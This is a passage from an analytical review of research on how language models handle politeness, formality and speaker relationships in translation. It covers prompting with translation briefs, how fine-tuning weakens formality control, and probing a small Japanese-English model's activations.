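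In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1, on this kind of sarcasm. The models labelled 100 Chinese dialogues, some from television and some written by an LLM, as polite, impolite or mock-polite. With only basic instructions, they got 72% to 86% right. With definitions and examples of the three categories, they got 83% to 88%, and no model did worse. The definitions said nothing about the particular dialogues, so the models may already have been able to detect some of the sarcasm but not checked for it.

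A closer analysis of one model, Kimi K2, found that it sometimes mistook mock politeness for sincere politeness. But the whole dataset is small enough that one dialogue changes a score by a percentage point. The study also didn't include translation, and a model that recognises sarcasm could still fail to convey it in another language.

### Telling the model who is writing to whom

English often leaves out the relationship between people that a translation has to express. When Tenzer and colleagues described this relationship in their email prompts, Japanese readers' ratings rose slightly. Merx and colleagues tested such instructions on a much larger scale, translating from English into more than 50 languages.

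One of their examples is the sentence "I am glad that you agree". Without further information, a model translated it into French as *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, with the formal *vous*. When instructed to "Translate as a casual, sarcastic message between female friends in a messenger chat", the model wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*, roughly "Oh, great that you agree, finally".

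Merx and colleagues measure "adaptedness", meaning how well a translation fits the audience, tone and purpose in the instruction. Scores run from 0 (not adapted) to 100 (perfectly adapted). Native speakers' scores for adaptedness and meaning had a correlation of 0.86, which is unsurprising because a garbled translation usually gets the tone wrong too. The two scores differed most often in conversations.

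An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the full set of translations. Its adaptedness scores correlated with the native speaker's at 0.82 in French but only 0.54 in Khmer, so small differences in its Khmer scores mean little.

The main test used French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. Instructions raised average adaptedness by 11.1 points for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, 9.1 points for the 27-billion version and 10.2 points for the newer Gemma 4 31B. The smallest model, with four billion parameters, gained only 1.9 points. In Javanese, the longer prompt often made this model answer in Indonesian or fail to translate, and these failures rose from 7.0% to 45.5% of its outputs.

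The gains also depended on the type of text. With the 27-billion-parameter model, they averaged 16.5 points for conversation and 14.8 for social media comments, but only 2.5 for how-to guides. The wording of a chat message depends on the people involved much more than the wording of a recipe does.

In the larger test, Arabic and Japanese gained 20 to 28 points, while French, Italian and Dutch gained 13 to 16. This fits the idea that the facts matter most where grammar or forms of address force the translator to choose a social relation. In the appendix by Merx and colleagues, Gujarati gained 17.8 points and Zulu 14.2, compared with 14.0 for French. These figures contradict their claim that languages with very little training data, such as Gujarati and Zulu, benefit little.

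The judge had the instruction even when the translator didn't, so a translation could lose points for missing sarcasm that nothing in the English sentence revealed. This is a reasonable way to test whether extra facts help, but a low score doesn't mean the original translation was bad.

It is less clear that instructions improve accuracy. In French, scores for meaning rose by 2.4 points when the judge was given the instruction and fell by 2.3 when it wasn't. A judge that isn't told the message is sarcastic may reasonably object to the added "finally".

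Studies of professional translation briefs support the same conclusion. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, Kayano and Sugawara (2025) conclude that adding specifications to the process, with human oversight, can improve translations in ways that match professional practice. According to Merx and colleagues, this and similar studies each cover a single language pair, typically with three to five passages.

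### Describing the situation or naming the tone

A translation brief usually gives the model facts and also tells it what to do with them. That made the results of the four briefs in the checklist study hard to interpret. Merx and colleagues tested the two parts separately with the 27-billion model. One version of each instruction only described the situation, such as a conversation between two female friends. The other only gave the tone, such as "Use casual, colloquial language". The table shows how much of the full instruction's benefit each version achieved:

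| Language | Situation only | Tone only |
|---|---|---|
| French | 69% | 67% |
| Indonesian | 86% | 82% |
| Ukrainian | 76% | 61% |
| Khmer | 46% | 51% |
| Javanese | 42% | 79% |

In French and Indonesian, the model did about as well when the prompt described the situation as when it named the tone. It could evidently produce the way friends talk and lacked only the information that these people were friends. In Javanese, describing the situation helped much less than naming the tone. The model could write more casually on request but was worse at working out when to do so. This failure comes from missing knowledge of Javanese conventions, which more facts about the writer and reader wouldn't supply.

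A further test used CoCoA-MT, the formality benchmark that is scored by checking for marked phrases, without an LLM judge. When the prompt asked for a formal or informal register, the same model produced the right one 95.0% of the time, averaged over eight languages. When the prompt only described a situation, the figure was 93.1%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The 93.1% comes from a second attempt. In the first, one of the situations meant to call for formal language was a public discussion forum where two people had just met. The model used formal language there 89.8% of the time in Hindi and 72.3% in Japanese, but only 7.4% in German and 2.1% in Spanish. Merx and colleagues argue that this reflects real differences in how strangers address each other online, and they replaced the forum with a professional conference. Their explanation is convincing, but because they chose the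 new situation after seeing the results, the final score may be higher than a fresh test would give. Like other scores from this benchmark, it also leaves out translations with no marked phrase.

Longer instructions were not always better. A brief that named the register and also described the audience and type of text averaged about 88%, but only 71.1% in Hindi. The extra details may have distracted the model or suggested a different level of formality.

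### Facts that the model doesn't use

Often the surrounding text already shows who is talking to whom. If missing facts were the whole problem, giving the model the full paragraph should help. Merx and colleagues found that it barely did, unless the model first wrote its own brief. These are the average adaptedness scores for the five languages:

| What the model receives | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
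|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| The sentence marked in its paragraph | 80.3 | 88.1 |
| The sentence and the model's own brief, based on the paragraph | 89.0 | 95.4 |
| The sentence and a brief edited by people | 91.7 | 97.4 |

Gemma 4 gained 80% as much from a brief it wrote itself as from one edited by people. Most of the useful information must therefore have been in the paragraph, or easy to guess from it, but the model didn't use that information until it had written it out. GPT-5.4 also gained much less from the paragraph (2.9 points) than from an edited brief (10.4).

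This doesn't work for every kind of fact. In a test of grammatical gender, the only clue to a person's gender was in the previous sentence. The 27-billion-parameter model got 47.0% right without that sentence, 67.5% with it, 60.7% with its own brief and 72.9% when the prompt stated the gender. The model's brief was meant to cover the setting, audience and tone, so it may sometimes have left the gender out.

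Users can ask the model to describe the relationship between writer and recipient before it translates. An office worker can then correct a wrong guess about who outranks whom, which would be hard to spot in a finished Japanese email.

### What the default looks like

Merx and colleagues suggest that models fall back on the written style that dominates their training data. The formality of this default evidently depends on the content of the sentence. With no instruction about register, the 27-billion-parameter model used formal German in 78.0% of the scorable customer-service translations but only 10.6% of those from online chats. The default also varies between languages, as the chat translations were formal 65.8% of the time in French and 2.7% in Spanish.

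In languages where the model was more formal by default, its uninstructed translations of social media posts tended to have lower adaptedness (rank correlation −0.96). News translations showed almost no such relationship. This supports the explanation, but the comparison covers only seven languages, which differ in many other ways.

A study of English feedback shows models' habits more clearly because its prompts stated all the relevant facts. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked people and three LLMs to respond to someone who wanted an opinion on something, such as their presentation. The scenario gave the respondent's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and usually a goal, which was to be informative, to make the person feel good, or both.

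Zhao and Hawkins classified the answers using Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies. Both people and models used more positive politeness, such as compliments, when the performance was better. But the models still used a lot of negative politeness, such as hedging and indirect wording, where people used less. For example, a model is more likely to hedge its praise when a person might say "I loved it".

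If the same habit affects translation, a warm note to a friend could come out reserved. The habit might also contribute to the weak pull towards neutral politeness in Havaldar and colleagues' results. However, the overall difference in strategies was small, and other people preferred the models' answers to the human ones in 66% of comparisons. A reader who likes a carefully worded answer may still object to a translation that replaces a friend's enthusiasm with careful wording.

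Zhao and Hawkins suspect that training models to be harmless makes them too cautious, but they didn't test this. The models date from 2024, and the task involved no translation.

### When training makes a model ignore the request

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence about the role of training. They tested how well Llama 3.1 8B Instruct controlled formality before and after further training on a million examples of translation between Spanish and English. The test sentences and instructions stayed the same, so harder sentences or missing facts can't explain the change in the model's control of formality.

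| | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| General translation quality (COMET, Spanish and English) | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Requested formality, into Spanish | 86.6% | 56.1% |
| Requested formality, into German | 94.0% | 58.8% |

The formality test asks for both a formal and an informal version of each sentence. A model that ignored the request and wrote the same translation twice would be right half the time, so a score of 56.1% is only slightly better than ignoring it. For example, when asked for a formal translation of "I am with you there, what is your favorite movie?", the trained model used the familiar *contigo* ("with you"). The score dropped in German even though the new training data contained no German, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of translating while ignoring the rest of the instruction.

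A developer who looked only at COMET would have concluded that the training had worked. Tests of general ability can mislead in the same way. Elastic weight consolidation, a method of protecting existing skills, discourages changes to the parameters that matter most for a chosen set of tasks. It kept the model's average on general benchmarks at 65.1, compared with 66.8 before the training and 55.8 with ordinary fine-tuning, but Spanish formality control still fell to 55.5%.

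Mixing examples of formality and gender control into the training data raised the Spanish score to 95.1%. This depended on the wording of the prompt, because the model had largely memorised how to respond to one phrase. In a separate run, where the added formality examples used the phrase "form of address" but the test used the word "tone", the score was 53.8%.

These results come from one fairly small model and may not apply to large general-purpose LLMs. They matter most for companies that fine-tune a model for translation. These companies should test formality before and after fine-tuning, with several wordings of the request.

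### Looking inside a model

If a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, represent the relationship but its output doesn't reflect it, missing facts can't explain the failure. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, looked for Japanese social information in the activations of TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese-English model.

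Braun wrote 56 pairs of prompts for each of four features. The two prompts in a pair differ in the situation, such as who is talking to whom. A probe, which is a simple classifier, then tries to tell from the activations which situation the model has just read. These are its best results at the end of the prompt, where 0.50 is chance:

| Feature | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Level of honorifics | 0.96 |
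| Indirect refusal | 0.95 |
| Who an omitted subject refers to | 0.48 |
| Whether someone belongs to the speaker's group | 0.38 |

The honorifics result shows that information about the relationship reaches the middle of the network, but not that the model can choose the right verb. A prompt about a client's manager contains different words from one about a friend, and the probe may be detecting those words. Braun rejects the high score for indirect refusal partly because the two prompts in each of those pairs also differed in irrelevant ways.

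The low scores don't prove that the information is missing either. The model may represent it in a form that a simple classifier can't detect, or compute it only while generating text.

To check whether the model used these features, Braun measured how often its preferred continuation changed with the situation. The reported rates were 93% for honorifics, 77% for omitted subjects, 79% for group membership and 43% for refusals. But these rates don't fit the accuracy figures in the same table. For refusals, the model preferred the correct continuation in 0% of cases in one situation and 2% in the other. If the same continuation is correct in both situations, the model's preference can have changed in at most 2% of the pairs. If the correct continuation switches with the situation, the preference must have changed in at least 98%. Neither fits the reported 43%, and the figures for honorifics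 are inconsistent too.

The study therefore supports a fairly modest conclusion: in one small model, the situation that determines honorifics is easy to detect in the activations, but the other features are not. Braun also describes a way to strengthen a feature by adding to the activations while the model writes, but hasn't yet tested it. If strengthening the signal for a senior reader made the model choose humble verbs, that would be much better evidence that the signal affects its wording.

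### Where the causes remain mixed

The fine-tuning experiment isolates one cause well, because the model had followed the same instructions before fine-tuning. The feedback study also largely rules out missing facts, since every prompt stated the speaker's opinion. In Bengali, GPT-4o used far fewer honorifics when it translated its own English text than when it wrote directly in Bengali. Misreading and missing facts are unlikely explanations, because the model had written the source itself and knew the person's name both times. But it may have been following the English too closely rather than falling back on a default Bengali style.

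The benefit of translation briefs is harder to explain. A brief can supply a missing fact, draw attention to a fact the model already had, or allow it to translate more freely. Comparing a brief with the bare paragraph helps to separate the first two effects, but the briefs also described the tone. A fairer comparison would use a brief that repeated only facts from the paragraph.

A model that hasn't learned a convention can appear to be following a default. If it writes plain Javanese to an elder even though its input identifies the recipient as one, it may not have learned the respectful form, or it may have learned the form but not when to use it. Asking for the form by name distinguishes these possibilities. It also helps to ask the model to write a similar message from scratch. If it uses the right form there but not in translation, the problem is probably with translating.

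The studies also cover different tasks. The main study of misreading covers translation from Indian languages into English, the study of instructions covers translation out of English, and the studies of feedback and activations don't involve translation. The results therefore can't show which cause is most common for any one language pair. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model on the same messages in three steps. They would first check whether it understands the messages, then tell it the relationship between the people involved, and finally tell it which form to use.
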